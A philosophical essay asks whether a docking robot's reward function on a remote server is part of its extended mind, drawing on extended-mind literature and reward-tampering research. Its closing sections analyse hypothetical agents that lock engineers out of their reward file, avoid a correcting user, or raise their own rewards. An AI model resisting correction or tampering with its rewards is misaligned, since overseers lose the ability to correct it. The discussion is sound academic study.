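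One could also defend the extended mind without functionalism. Drayson argues that the parity principle doesn't depend on it. Under the principle, playing a certain role is normally enough for something to count as mental, but this doesn't imply that a mental state consists in playing that role. This defence is less useful here because Arpaly and Schroeder's theory is itself functional. Still, their method of starting from real animals resembles what Drayson calls psychofunctionalism, whose supporters take the roles from scientific psychology and aren't particularly concerned to allow for minds very different from ours, such as those of Martians. A reward theorist who describes the role in this much detail avoids most of the bloat, but also has less reason to think that a robot with two stored estimates has desires.

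### Four more candidates

Clark and Chalmers support their view of coupled systems with a remark about removal. If we take away the external component, the system performs worse, just as it would if we took away part of its brain. A server passes this test while the docking robot is learning. So do several other things that engineers might use:

- A sensor in the floor tells the server when the robot has docked, because the engineers don't trust the robot's own report.
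- A simulator lets the engineers train the policy before they build the robot. It calculates where each command would take the robot, and so produces the state that the server rewards.
- Three people watch recordings of 10,000 attempts and label each one neat or clumsy. The engineers then fit the server's scoring program to these labels.
- A power station supplies the server and the charger.

If we remove any of these from a set-up that relies on it, the robot learns less or nothing. To distinguish the server on the grounds that it does the rewarding, we have to know which part of the set-up does the rewarding, and engineers can divide that work in several ways.

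### Dividing the calculation

Suppose the robot should get a reward of 1 if it stops within 5 centimetres of the charger's centre, and 0 otherwise. Something has to measure the distance, compare it with 5 centimetres, and output the reward.

| Arrangement | What reaches the server | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| Camera above the charger | A picture of the floor | Measures, compares and sends 1 or 0 |
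| Distance sensor | A distance, such as 3 or 8 | Compares and sends 1 or 0 |
| Round pressure plate, 5 centimetres in radius | "On" or "off" | Sends 1 or 0 |
| Pressure plate with its own transmitter | Nothing | There is no server |

In all four arrangements, the robot gets a reward of 1 if it stops at 3 centimetres and 0 if it stops at 8, and it learns the same things at the same speed. But the reward function is a fairly elaborate program in the first arrangement and hardly more than a switch in the third, because the size of a metal plate does what a line of code did before.

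We can write this as r = h(g(f(w))), where w is the robot's position, f measures the distance, g compares it with 5, and h turns the answer into a number. We can call the whole chain the reward function, with the robot's position as its input, or only h, with "near enough" as its input. The three steps give us four places to draw the line between the world and the function, including after h, where the world delivers a 1. The reward signal is the same wherever we draw it.

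The boundaries of a reward function are harder to identify than those of Otto's notebook. We may disagree about whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind, but we know which object we are disagreeing about. If only what runs on the server can be part of the robot, engineers can shrink the robot's mind by replacing a camera with a pressure plate, even though nothing changes for the robot. If the whole chain that produces the reward counts, the plate is part of the robot's mind, and it is hard to explain why the floor around it isn't.

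It is as hard to say where a rat's reward function starts as where a robot's does, but few people worry about the rat's because all the possible starting points are inside the rat. When a robot's reward function is external, the choice of starting point determines how much of the laboratory counts as part of the robot.

### One server and 1,000 robots

Suppose the laboratory builds 1,000 docking robots and connects them all to one server, which sends a robot a reward of 1 whenever that robot docks. If the server is part of each robot's cognitive system, all 1,000 systems share a part.

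The extended-mind thesis is compatible with two agents sharing a part. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert describes the thesis as the claim that cognitive states include things in the environment as wholes include their proper parts. Two wholes can share a proper part, as two terraced houses share a wall. Clark and Chalmers imagine modules that people could plug into their brains, and claim that a module's work is cognitive whenever it is plugged in. They don't say that a module has to belong to one person.

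But how much the robots share depends on what counts as part of each agent. If it is the server itself or the rule the server applies, the robots share it. If it is the server's activity, they share much less, because the computation that follows robot 17's docking is a different event from the one that follows robot 18's.

Saying that the robots share a desire goes a step further. Two people who both want tea have the same type of desire, but each has her own, and one can lose hers while the other keeps hers. Similarly, if engineers disconnect robot 17 and erase its estimates, the other 999 go on as before. Robot 17 also gets nothing when robot 18 docks, so if each robot wants anything, it wants to be the one that docks. With 1,000 robots and one free charger, these desires conflict, which a single shared desire could hardly do.

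A defender should therefore say that the robots have 1,000 desires of one type, and that the things that realize these desires share a part. On Pober's theory, the desires are only approximately alike, since robots that have docked more often have higher estimates. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the desires are equally strong, because the server gives every robot a reward of 1.

The engineers could instead send a 1 to every robot whenever any of them docks. The robots' rewards would then all depend on the same event, and it would be more natural to say they share a goal. But each robot would still learn separately, and we could disconnect one without affecting what the others want. Even here, "the fleet wants a robot to dock" seems to be a convenient summary of 1,000 similar facts about individual robots.

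### Three limits

A defender who wants to count the server, but not the power station, as part of the agent needs a criterion that separates them. Three criteria have some plausibility: a part must evaluate outcomes, it must meet the coupling conditions, or it must be integrated with the rest of the system.

| Candidate | Evaluates outcomes? | Meets the coupling conditions? | Integrated with the rest? |
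|---|---|---|---|
| Server's scoring rule | Yes | Roughly, during learning | Barely |
| Floor sensor | Only if it does the comparing | As well as the server | Barely |
| Simulator | Not by moving the robot | As well as the server | Yes, for a simulated robot |
| People who label outcomes | Yes | Not after they have finished | No |
| Electricity supply | No | Yes, except that there is nothing to endorse | Yes, since everything depends on it |

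Requiring evaluation excludes the electricity supply and most of the simulator. In Ms. Pac-Man, it would include the emulator code that raises the score but not the code that moves the ghosts. This is a strange boundary inside a single program, but perhaps not an impossible one. The requirement also includes the people who label outcomes, at least if they judge neatness rather than merely record whether the robot touched the charger, because the server bases its scores on their judgements. If engineers divide the calculation so that a metal plate does the comparing, the plate may count as an evaluator too.

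The coupling conditions have the opposite weakness. They exclude the labellers once the labels are in, because nothing relies on them any more. But a learner relies on a floor sensor or a simulator as constantly as it relies on the server, and accepts their output just as automatically. Requiring each part to supply information would exclude electricity, but not the sensor, the simulator or the cable.

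Integration was the best answer to Sprevak, but the server is not very well integrated with the docking robot. It receives one bit and returns one number, and in the fleet it does the same for 999 other robots. Under Rupert's test, the electricity supply would qualify before the server, because the supply contributes to everything the robot does. One could also require that the contribution vary with the task, which the current mostly doesn't, but that wouldn't help the server, which is involved in only one task.

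None of the three limits admits only the reward function. Wadham's point about pens suggests combining them, and requiring both evaluation and present coupling comes much closer. This combination excludes the power station, the labellers and the simulator's physics, but includes the server's rule, and includes the floor sensor only when it does some of the evaluating. However, the combination looks chosen to give this result, and a critic could fairly ask why these two features and no others should set the boundary of a mind.

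The reward-based theory of desire gives its own reason to limit what counts as part of a desire. If a desire consists in a link between the robot's representation of docking and a reward signal, its realizer runs from the representation to the signal. In version B, the representation is the robot's own bit for "docked", so the link runs from that bit through the cable to the server and back. The charger and the floor come before the link, and electricity only keeps it working. The cable is part of the link, but nobody objects to counting the nerve fibres in a rat's reward system as part of that system. If the floor sensor detects docking and the robot doesn't, the robot may have no representation of docking, and so no desire to dock on this theory, wherever the server is. Someone who already accepts Arpaly and Schroeder's theory can therefore stop most of the bloat without a general mark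 of the mental. This helps only with the parts of a desire, and a cognitive system can include much else.

### Limits based on history

Clark and Rowlands both try to limit what counts as cognitive by using proper functions, the purposes that things have because of how they came about. Clark's version is the selection test that excluded the sound of rain on a window. Rowlands adds that a cognitive process has to belong to somebody, which excludes the entries in a telephone directory because nobody owns them in the relevant way.

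*Superdupersizing the Mind* argues against using a thing's history to decide whether it is part of the mind. Human lungs may be partly adapted to speech, so if speech supports thought, this test would count the lungs as parts of the mind. The test also excludes too much. If an exact duplicate of Clark's water-spitting robot came together by accident, the same explanations would apply to both robots, yet only the original would have an extended cognitive process. The article finds this inconsistent with active externalism, which was supposed to concern what external things do now. It also doubts Rowlands's idea of ownership, which depends on a connection with the owner's conscious life, because people can also become conscious of what is in the Yellow Pages.

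A historical limit also gives poor results for reward. The engineers installed the floor sensor and hired the labellers to help the robot learn, so both seem to pass, along with the server. The scoring rule in Ms. Pac-Man seems to fail, because it originally served only human players, yet it has a much better claim to be a reward function than a floor sensor does. If researchers gave the rule a new function when they started to use it, then almost anything that engineers use on purpose would pass too.

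### Tomasik on carving up a program

If no limit is entirely satisfactory, there may be no natural boundary. Tomasik (2014) reaches roughly this view through ethics. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, he argues that even simple reinforcement learning agents deserve a very small amount of moral consideration, then asks what exactly the agent is. In a program written as one long series of instructions, it may be unclear which lines belong to the agent and which to its environment. He doesn't think people have perfectly sharp boundaries either, since our surroundings affect our bodies and our bodies affect our minds.

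Tomasik holds that we draw conceptual boundaries around relatively connected and stable parts because this helps us describe what is going on. We can draw such a boundary around an agent and still recognise that it is part of a larger program, which "may also matter in its own right". He compares the program and the agent to a country and its citizens. If the United States were conscious, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has suggested it might be, its citizens would still be conscious and still matter.

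This greatly weakens the bloat objection. If boundaries are conveniences, counting the power station as part of the robot is very inconvenient rather than mistaken. Unlike the proposal that agency depends on a frame of reference, Tomasik's view also suggests where to draw the boundary in ordinary cases. The docking robot's motors, sensors and estimates stay together and interact constantly, while the server sends one number per trial, so the casing is a sensible boundary. We could describe the fleet as 1,000 agents, one large system, or both.

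This gives little support to the defender of an extended reward function, because if excluding the server is only a matter of convenience, so is including it. Clark and Chalmers come closer to this position than one might expect. They decline to argue about the standard use of "belief" and recommend a wider use because it makes the notion more unified and more useful in explanation. A wider notion of the robot might be useful in the same way, since one mention of the server explains why 1,000 robots all came to prefer their chargers. But the server explains this equally well if we treat it as a common cause outside the robots.

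For Tomasik's purpose, drawing several boundaries at once creates a counting problem. If each of the 1,000 robots, together with the server, matters a little, and the fleet does too, we may count the server's work 1,001 times. If we count it only once, as part of the larger program, each robot's moral importance depends on the rest of its machinery. Tomasik tentatively suggests that incoming reward may be connected with liking, and learned tendencies to act with wanting. If so, including the server within a robot's boundary would add more to the robot's liking than to its wanting.

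### Goals made out of smaller goals

*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a philosophical talk, proposes a limit on what counts as part of a mind that is meant to be principled, not just convenient. It develops a suggestion that Daniel Dennett made late in his career, influenced by Terrence Deacon, that a genuine mind has parts that themselves care about something, in a simpler way. On this proposal, the parts of a mind must constitute its goals rather than only serve them, as the parts of an ordinary machine do.

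The abstract compares a stereotypical corporation with a club of volunteers. A corporation still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but a club's goals change when it gains or loses a member, because they come from the various things its members want. A club is also harder to fool. False numbers in a spreadsheet might satisfy a corporation's desire for profit, whereas falsely satisfying a club would require deceiving each member about something different. The abstract offers the club's kind of integration as a possible way to separate the mental from the environment in the extended-mind debate, and mentions Sprevak in that connection.

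The docking robot is clearly like a corporation in that we can replace its motors, camera and battery, and the server will still give a reward of 1 for docking. The server is also easy to fool, since a brick on the pressure plate will earn the robot a reward while it wanders. The fleet is no better, because replacing robot 412 doesn't change what the other robots learn to do.

Replacing a part of a robot could change the robot's goal, as replacing a member changes a club's. Suppose a robot's battery has a set point of 100 per cent and its motor a set point of 40 degrees, and reward is the total fall in distance from the two set points, counting a percentage point and a degree as equal. The robot is at 60 per cent and 45 degrees. A trip to a charger in the sun would take it to 80 per cent and 65 degrees, for a reward of 20 − 20 = 0. Resting in the shade would only cool the motor to 40 degrees,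 for a reward of 5, so the robot learns to rest. If engineers fit a motor that works best at 60 degrees, and so has a set point of 60, the same trip earns 20 + 10 = 30 and the same rest earns −5, so the robot learns to charge.

Having a set point is not enough for desire homuncularism, because a motor can have one without caring about its temperature. The abstract follows Deacon in looking for parts that actively maintain themselves, as living things do, though it allows that something non-biological could have such parts. The comparison with clubs doesn't establish this demanding requirement. It shows that some goals depend on a system's parts in a way that others don't, but not that a system with one fixed goal can't really want anything. A person with a single overwhelming desire seems to want it very much. The proposal may also have its own bloat problem, since it leaves open whether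 highly integrated clubs and nations have moral status.

If the proposal is right, it excludes the power station, the simulator and the cable, but it also excludes the server. A single rule on a server is the kind of centralised goal that the abstract contrasts with real caring. In the robot with two set points, engineers could move the reward calculation to a server, but the set points would still come with the battery and the motor.

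## The designer's control over the reward function

An engineer can edit a file on the docking robot's server so that the robot is rewarded for wandering instead of docking. Nobody can change what a rat's hypothalamus rewards so easily. This difference doesn't settle whether the reward function belongs to the robot, though many people will think that a function somebody else controls can't. "Control" covers several facts: the designer wrote the function, she can change it whenever she likes, it expresses what she wants, and the robot never endorsed it. Each fact suggests a different objection, and some of the objections are better than others.

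### Authorship

One could argue that a standard belongs to whoever made it for her own purposes. The designer made the reward function for her purposes, so it is hers and not the robot's.

Rats didn't write their reward functions either. They evolved to like food, and nobody concludes that the liking isn't theirs. An objector can reply that evolution, unlike a designer, has no purposes. But shepherds do, and they bred collies over many generations to be keen on herding sheep. A collie still wants to herd a flock, however useful this is to the shepherd.

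People also get many of their preferences from other people. Greenwood (2015), in *Is mind extended or scaffolded?*, argues that the most important outside resources for thinking are those that build brains. Greenwood finds these resources in emotional development, where an adult and an infant influence each other, though not equally. If a father's smiles teach a baby to enjoy company, the enjoyment is the baby's, even if the father hoped for that.

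The argument also applies to version A of the robot, because the designer wrote the program on the chip as well. If the designer's authorship excludes the reward function on the server from the agent, it excludes the one on the chip too, so the distance to the server is irrelevant.

### Access

A different argument starts from the premise that anything an outsider can change at will is not part of the system. The designer can change the reward function at will, so it isn't part of the robot.

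Drugs and brain stimulation are counterexamples to the premise. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains. The rats could press a button to stimulate themselves, and they pressed it so compulsively that they neglected food and sleep. An experimenter who controls the current can turn the button's reward on and off, but the rat's reward system is still part of the rat. An appetite suppressant is even more like an edit to a reward function, since it makes the same meal less rewarding. A doctor who prescribes one doesn't make the patient's appetite any less a part of her mind.

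A reward function's location also has little to do with how easily somebody can change it. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer. If version A of the docking robot worked like that, the engineers could change the reward function on its chip as easily as one on the server.

The docking robot differs from these animals because somebody both shaped its rewards on purpose and can change them at will. Each animal's rewards meet only one of those conditions.

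| Case | Did somebody shape the reward for a purpose? | Can somebody easily change it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Wild rat's liking for food | No | No |
| Collie's liking for herding | Yes | No |
| Rat with an electrode | Not originally | Yes |
| Docking robot | Yes | Yes |

Perhaps the designer's purpose and her continuing access to the reward function matter together, although neither matters by itself. A designer with both can watch what the robot does and adjust its rewards until it does what she wants. Neither evolution nor the breeder of a grown collie can do this.

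### A designer who keeps watching

Parsell (2005) reports Sterelny's worry about sabotage. Anyone who takes information from the outside world needs to be on guard, which is hard to combine with automatic endorsement. The docking robot has no guard against its server, even though its rewards come from an organisation with its own aims.

Sterelny doesn't think manipulation through shared resources is common, for reasons Timms and Spurrett set out in *Hostile Scaffolding*. Somebody who put up a false underground map couldn't know who would read it, when, or to what effect, and correct copies would be all around. Sterelny sees more danger in dealings between two parties with a lot at stake, such as when somebody alters Otto's notebook. By this reasoning, a reward server is among the more dangerous cases, because the robot has only one source of reward and no copy to compare it with, and the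 designer knows exactly which robot she is dealing with.

Timms and Spurrett think Sterelny is too optimistic even about less private cases. They define hostile scaffolding as external structure that changes a task's cognitive demands in a way that undermines the interests of the agent attempting it and serves another agent's. Their main example is the casino. One casino company planned a system that used each gambler's history to estimate how much he could lose before he stopped playing. Shortly before he reached this "pain point", an employee would bring him vouchers for a meal or more gambling. The interruptions annoyed the best customers, and casinos moved to less obtrusive methods, such as sending credits directly to the machine.

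Timms and Spurrett contrast this with a comedy sketch about a phrasebook that makes tourists say ridiculous things. They call the prank "ballistic" because the prankster has no contact with his victims once the book is published. Evolution is similarly ballistic, though they don't apply the word to it. It gave rats a taste for sweetness but can't intervene when a particular rat spends its time on saccharin. A designer can act more like the casino. If she sees the robot stopping just inside the 5-centimetre limit for earning a reward, she can reduce the limit to 3 centimetres the same day.

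This difference is real, but it mainly affects whose interests the robot's preferences will serve and how long those preferences will last. Whether it also affects what the robot's parts are is less clear. A gambler whose desire to continue was produced by clever adjustments still has that desire, and the casino makes money because he does. Timms and Spurrett say that they are concerned with scaffolding, not with the boundaries of minds.

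An edit to the reward function may not be hostile. Modern slot machines choose the outcome with a random number generator, then display reels that suggest better odds than the player has, which misleads her about her chances of winning the money she wants. An engineer who starts rewarding the robot for wandering changes what counts as doing well, without misleading it about how to dock, and the robot will soon do well by the new standard. For hard cases, Timms and Spurrett suggest treating the success conditions of the task as the agent's interest, but the edit replaces those conditions. We could call the edit hostile only if the robot had an interest that doesn't come from its rewards, such as keeping its battery charged.

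In *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett goes further and argues that an extended mind can be exploited in ways that a mind confined to the head can't. Cuckoos and other parasites get a host to act for their benefit, and if some of the host's thinking takes place outside its body, parasites have more places to interfere with it. If he is right, a reward function that outsiders can get at is what one would expect of an extended mind, so its exposure isn't evidence either way about whether the function is part of the robot's mind.

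### The designer's wishes

A third objection is that the reward function expresses the designer's wishes. Vedaie, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains*, quote Sutton and Barto's description of the reward signal as "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". They infer that the reward needs a third party, besides the agent and its environment, who created the problem and decides how to value the results. On this view, the reward function is a kind of message, and a message expresses its sender's wishes. The wish to have the robot dock is therefore the designer's, and it is a mistake to look for a second wish in the robot.

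But people often communicate a wish in order to create one in someone else. A parent who wants her son to like vegetables, and succeeds, doesn't own his liking for them. The two desires can also differ. In Everitt and colleagues' standard example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid towards a goal area. Its user wants diamonds there, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead, so an agent that learns from it will deliver rocks. If the function expresses a wish, it is one that nobody had, and we need to know the function, not the user's wish, to predict what the agent will do.

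The objection is right that the user's wish makes the function mistaken. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, discuss a fan of women's basketball who relies on an app for facts about the sport. The manufacturer finds a bug that sometimes produces wrong answers and fixes it without asking her. If the app is part of her mind, the manufacturer has altered her beliefs, but Clowes and colleagues find it hard to see why she would object, since she wanted correct information in the first place. The agent in the grid has no such wish. Changing the reward from rocks to diamonds is a correction from the user's point of view, but it makes everything worse by the standard of the function the agent has been learning from. Beliefs can be true or false whatever their owner thinks, but the only standard of that sort for the reward function is what its designer intended.

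Some agents fit the objection much better. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that tries to maximise the reward function the user intended, and treats what the user tells it as evidence about that function. If it trusts the user, it goes to her as soon as possible to learn what she wants. If it has desires, they are about her wishes, like those of a conscientious butler. But the butler's desire to please his employer is still his own, and he might keep it after she stopped caring whether he pleased her.

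### Endorsement

The remaining objection is that the robot never agreed to its reward function. Clark and Chalmers' condition of past endorsement would exclude the server, but it would also exclude a rat's liking for food. One could still object without relying on that condition, by arguing that if something moves me without my approval, it is a force acting on me and not part of what I want.

The robot would have difficulty supplying the approval. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extended Epistemology* describes a similar problem about Otto. The philosophers Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup propose that he must endorse his notebook's reliability without circularity, so he can't appeal to the notebook to show that it is reliable. If engineers gave the docking robot the ability to assess its own reward function, it would have to judge the function by some standard. If everything it values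 comes from its past rewards, it would probably approve of the function for giving 1 for docking, and that approval wouldn't be worth much. People are better off only to the extent that they can judge some of their values by their other values.

A desire also doesn't need its owner's approval to exist. In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction. He wants the drug, but he also wants not to act on that desire. If his disapproval meant that he didn't want the drug, he would have nothing to struggle against. On Frankfurt's account, he lacks freedom of the will with respect to the drug. Endorsing a desire may therefore matter a great deal to whether a person's desire is autonomous without mattering to whether she has it.

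### Having a desire and having it autonomously

The philosopher Alfred Mele separates these questions with a case of manipulation. Ann is a very hard-working philosopher who acquired her values in the ordinary way. Beth is equally talented but cares about many other things and works much less. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly study Ann and give Beth the same values overnight. Beth now wants to do philosophy all day, and she approves of this desire when she reflects on it. Mele thinks she still lacks Ann's autonomy because of how she acquired her new values. Frankfurt disagreed about the importance of history and thought that what counts is how a person's desires fit together now.

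Both sides agree that Beth wants to do philosophy, but they disagree about whether she is autonomous. The objections from access and from endorsement also seem to be about autonomy. If a designer rewrites a robot's rewards for her own benefit, this may be a good reason to say that the robot isn't autonomous. Concluding that it has no desires, or that the server plays no part in them, requires a further premise, which Beth's case suggests is false.

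Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, would connect the questions more closely. They distinguish whether a device is part of a person's cognition from whether it is part of her as an agent, but they think the second depends partly on whether she is in control or somebody is manipulating her. By this test, a server that the designer adjusts for her own purposes might be part of the robot's cognitive system but not part of the robot as an agent. However, Telakivi and colleagues are writing about people who can weigh moral reasons. The docking robot isn't in control of anything in their sense, so their test would probably exclude the chip too.

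### Butlin on goals that come from learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives a reason to doubt that a robot's goals must come from somebody else if its rewards do. He starts from the kind of function that depends on a thing's history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive and reproduce. Like natural selection, learning preserves things because of their effects, so it can also produce functions. But a heart has a function without having goals, so Butlin asks what kind of history produces goals.

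Butlin compares two kinds of trained program. An image classifier gets a picture, guesses what it shows, and then gets the right label. Its guess doesn't affect which picture comes next. A reinforcement learning system does affect its own next situation, and its learning rule takes account of this, so an action that earns nothing now can become more likely because it leads to reward later. We can then explain what the whole system does by how its behavior contributes to later reward. Butlin thinks that explaining behavior this way means attributing a goal to the system, and that only systems with this kind of training history are agents.

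The docking robot that travels from a corridor to a doorway and on to its charger meets this standard. It goes to the doorway because earlier visits to the doorway led to the charger. The robot that chooses between docking and wandering probably doesn't meet the standard. Its task is a bandit problem, meaning that its choices never change the situation it faces next. Butlin says that systems that solve such problems are not generally agents. So on his account, the simplest docking robot may have no goals, wherever its reward function is.

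For robots that qualify, the account answers the objection from authorship well. Butlin points out that every real form of learning comes from either natural selection or design, and he thinks the resulting goals can still belong to the learner. A robot also keeps its goals when engineers freeze its policy, since its actions still result from the same history. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, generally don't count a frozen policy as an agent.

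The drawback of this view is that history matters even when it makes no present difference. Suppose engineers copy a trained robot's estimates into a new one. The robots behave identically from then on, but the new one has never learned anything. Butlin says that a program that merely learns to copy an agent's choices from examples is not an agent, and he would presumably say the same of the new robot. He also accepts that a perfect replica of a human being, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent, which many readers will find hard to believe.

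Butlin doesn't ask who controls the rewards while a system is learning. A robot whose designer adjusts its rewards every day to suit herself could have the kind of history he requires. It would then have goals of its own in his sense, but might be only about as autonomous as Beth.

His account helps the extended-mind argument less than it may appear to, because it connects goals with past reward. The server may again be only part of the robot's history.

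### Reversing the rewards during learning

The designer can change the robot's preference by changing its rewards. Suppose the engineers reverse the rewards at midnight, when the two-option docking robot's estimates are 0.875 for docking and 0 for wandering. As before, one trial of each option changes these to 0.4375 and 0.5, so the robot now prefers wandering.

The change requires both trials. If the robot only docks, its estimate for docking halves each time but never reaches 0, so docking stays ahead. If it only wanders, a single trial raises the estimate for wandering to 0.5, still below docking's 0.875. A robot that never tried actions at random would keep docking forever, even though its server rewarded only wandering.

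If Arpaly and Schroeder are right about desire and the server is part of the robot's reward system, the robot's desire changed at midnight. Clowes and colleagues accept a similar result in a case where an intruder opens Otto's notebook while he is asleep and changes the museum's address from 53rd Street to 43rd Street. They say the edit changes what Otto believes, even though he hasn't woken up. A defender of the extended reward function could treat this as a precedent.

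In the morning, however, Otto sets off for 43rd Street, while the robot heads for its charger. If the robot never experiments, the supposed new desire would never explain anything it did.

On Pober's view, the robot's desire changed only as its estimates moved, so the server caused the change but was not part of what changed. That would rule out the parity argument's claim that the reward function helps to realize the robot's desires, but the function could still be part of the robot's cognitive system. From midnight on, the robot would have learned something different from each trial than it would have before, so something about the way it learns had changed before its estimates moved.

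Perhaps "desire" covers both pursuing something and being rewarded by it, which normally go together. Imagine that a woman takes a pill that, without her knowledge, stops wine from rewarding her. That evening she looks forward to a glass and pours one. It seems right to say that she wants the wine, and also that wine is no longer the kind of thing that satisfies her. One could likewise say that the midnight edit changed what rewards the robot, and that learning changed what it pursues some trials later. The server would then help determine whether the robot's desire lasts, which is a more modest role than the parity argument gives it, but a more plausible one.

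### Rival owners

If the designer relies on the reward function regularly, it might be part of her own extended mind. She wrote it, she can look at it whenever she wants, and she consciously endorsed it, which the robot never did. If she can't remember whether a docking 5 centimetres off centre is supposed to count, she can look it up in the code, roughly as Otto looks things up in his notebook.

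Like the memo on Chalmers's telephone, though, the reward function stores a belief about what the designer wants, not the desire itself. If a colleague secretly reversed the rewards, the designer wouldn't start to want a wandering robot. She would be annoyed when she found out, but the robot would eventually come to prefer wandering. This difference is a reason to connect the function with the robot's preferences rather than hers.

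The reward function could also be part of both the designer's mind and the robot's. Clowes and colleagues allow that a single resource, such as a public database of facts taken from Wikipedia, could be part of several people's extended minds. The designer uses the code as a record of a decision and the robot uses it as a source of reward, but this difference doesn't prevent the code from being part of both minds, if it can be part of two minds at all.

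The philosopher Keith Harris distinguishes two readings of the extended-mind thesis. On one, an individual's mental states depend partly on things outside the individual. On the other, the individual and those things form a wider system, and that system has the mental states. If we apply the second reading to the docking robot, the desire to dock belongs to the system of robot and server, not to the robot or the designer. This would avoid the awkward claim that something in another building belongs to the robot. But the argument would no longer be about what the robot wants, and we would have to decide whether the wider system also includes the designer.

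Telakivi and colleagues use a distinction that may help with that decision. A person with a device that has no autonomy forms an extended agent, whereas two autonomous agents acting together form a collective agent. The server can't decide anything for itself, so it and the robot would form an extended agent. The designer can make her own decisions, so adding her would produce at most a collective agent, in which she keeps her own mind and reasons.

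The case is harder when a trainer presses a reward button, because the reward function is then something in her head. Clowes and colleagues point out that if one person is part of another's mind, a rule against altering anyone else's extended mind without permission would stop her from changing her own mind. The rule has some appeal, and they quote Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo's view that modifying an AI system that extends somebody's mind should be compared to modifying the person's brain. But a trainer who decides she has been too lenient about neat dockings has altered the robot's reward function, and it would be absurd if she needed the robot's consent. This is a reason to treat her as somebody who influences the robot and not as a part of it.

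### Agents that judge by their present reward function

The robot discussed so far never anticipates an edit. A more capable agent could predict that the engineers were about to change its reward function, and its response would depend on which function it used to judge its plans.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent standard if it maximises the reward it will actually receive. If Θₜ stands for the reward function in force at time t and Sₜ for the state of the world at that time, a standard agent making a choice at time k maximises

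R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

An agent with what they call current-RF optimization uses the reward function it has at the time of choosing, Θₖ, to score every future state:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Such an agent must still assume something about its later choices. It may account for the fact that it will use the new reward function after an edit, or plan as if it would keep using the current one.

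Suppose the docking robot can plan and has ten trials left. The engineers will reverse the rewards before the next trial unless the robot locks the file, which carries no penalty.

| How the robot plans | Value of locking the file | Value of permitting the edit | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whichever function is in force at the time | 10, from docking | 10, from wandering | Has no preference |
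| By its present function, allowing for its later choices | 10, from docking | 0, since it will wander | Locks the file |
| By its present function, ignoring the effect on its later choices | 10, from docking | 10, since it expects to go on docking | Leaves the file alone |

If the new function gave 2 for wandering, the standard robot would welcome the edit, because permitting it would be worth 20. If the robot could edit the file itself, it would have a reason to set the reward for everything as high as possible.

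The agents in Everitt and colleagues' grid differ in the same way. In their version of the task, a user corrects the reward function if the agent passes her, and the agent can change the function itself on certain squares. An ideal standard agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. An agent that judges by its present function and considers how changing it would affect its later choices avoids the user and the squares, and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that ignores this effect neither avoids the user nor touches the squares, and ends up gathering diamonds as she intended. It may waste some effort by pushing rocks into the goal area and later having to remove them to make room for diamonds.

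The agent that protects its reward function arguably treats the function as its own, like a parent who would refuse a drug that made her stop loving her children, even if she knew she would be perfectly happy afterwards. The standard agent seems to treat its reward function like any other feature of the world, exploiting it while it lasts and exchanging it for a better one when possible.

But protecting something is different from owning it. The protective agent guards its reward function only because the function will determine its later choices. It would guard a bridge for the same sort of reason if it needed the bridge to move rocks. And an agent that doesn't resist edits may still judge everything it does by its present function. A 20-year-old student who expects to be more conservative at 50 doesn't have to prevent that change for her present opinions to be her own. Both agents use their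 present function to decide what is worth doing, which seems closer to having values of one's own than guarding the function does.

Everitt and colleagues mention in passing that people often consider the reward process part of the agent, but they don't argue for this, and their results don't depend on it. Still, the design they describe supports the extended-mind argument better than an ordinary learner does, because the agent applies its reward function before it acts, as does the robot whose server scores its predictions. If the engineers reversed the rewards on its server at midnight, it would wander on its first trial the next morning, so it would be natural to say that what it wants changed at midnight. If it had predicted the edit and taken its later choices into account, it would also have had a reason to lock the engineers out the evening before.
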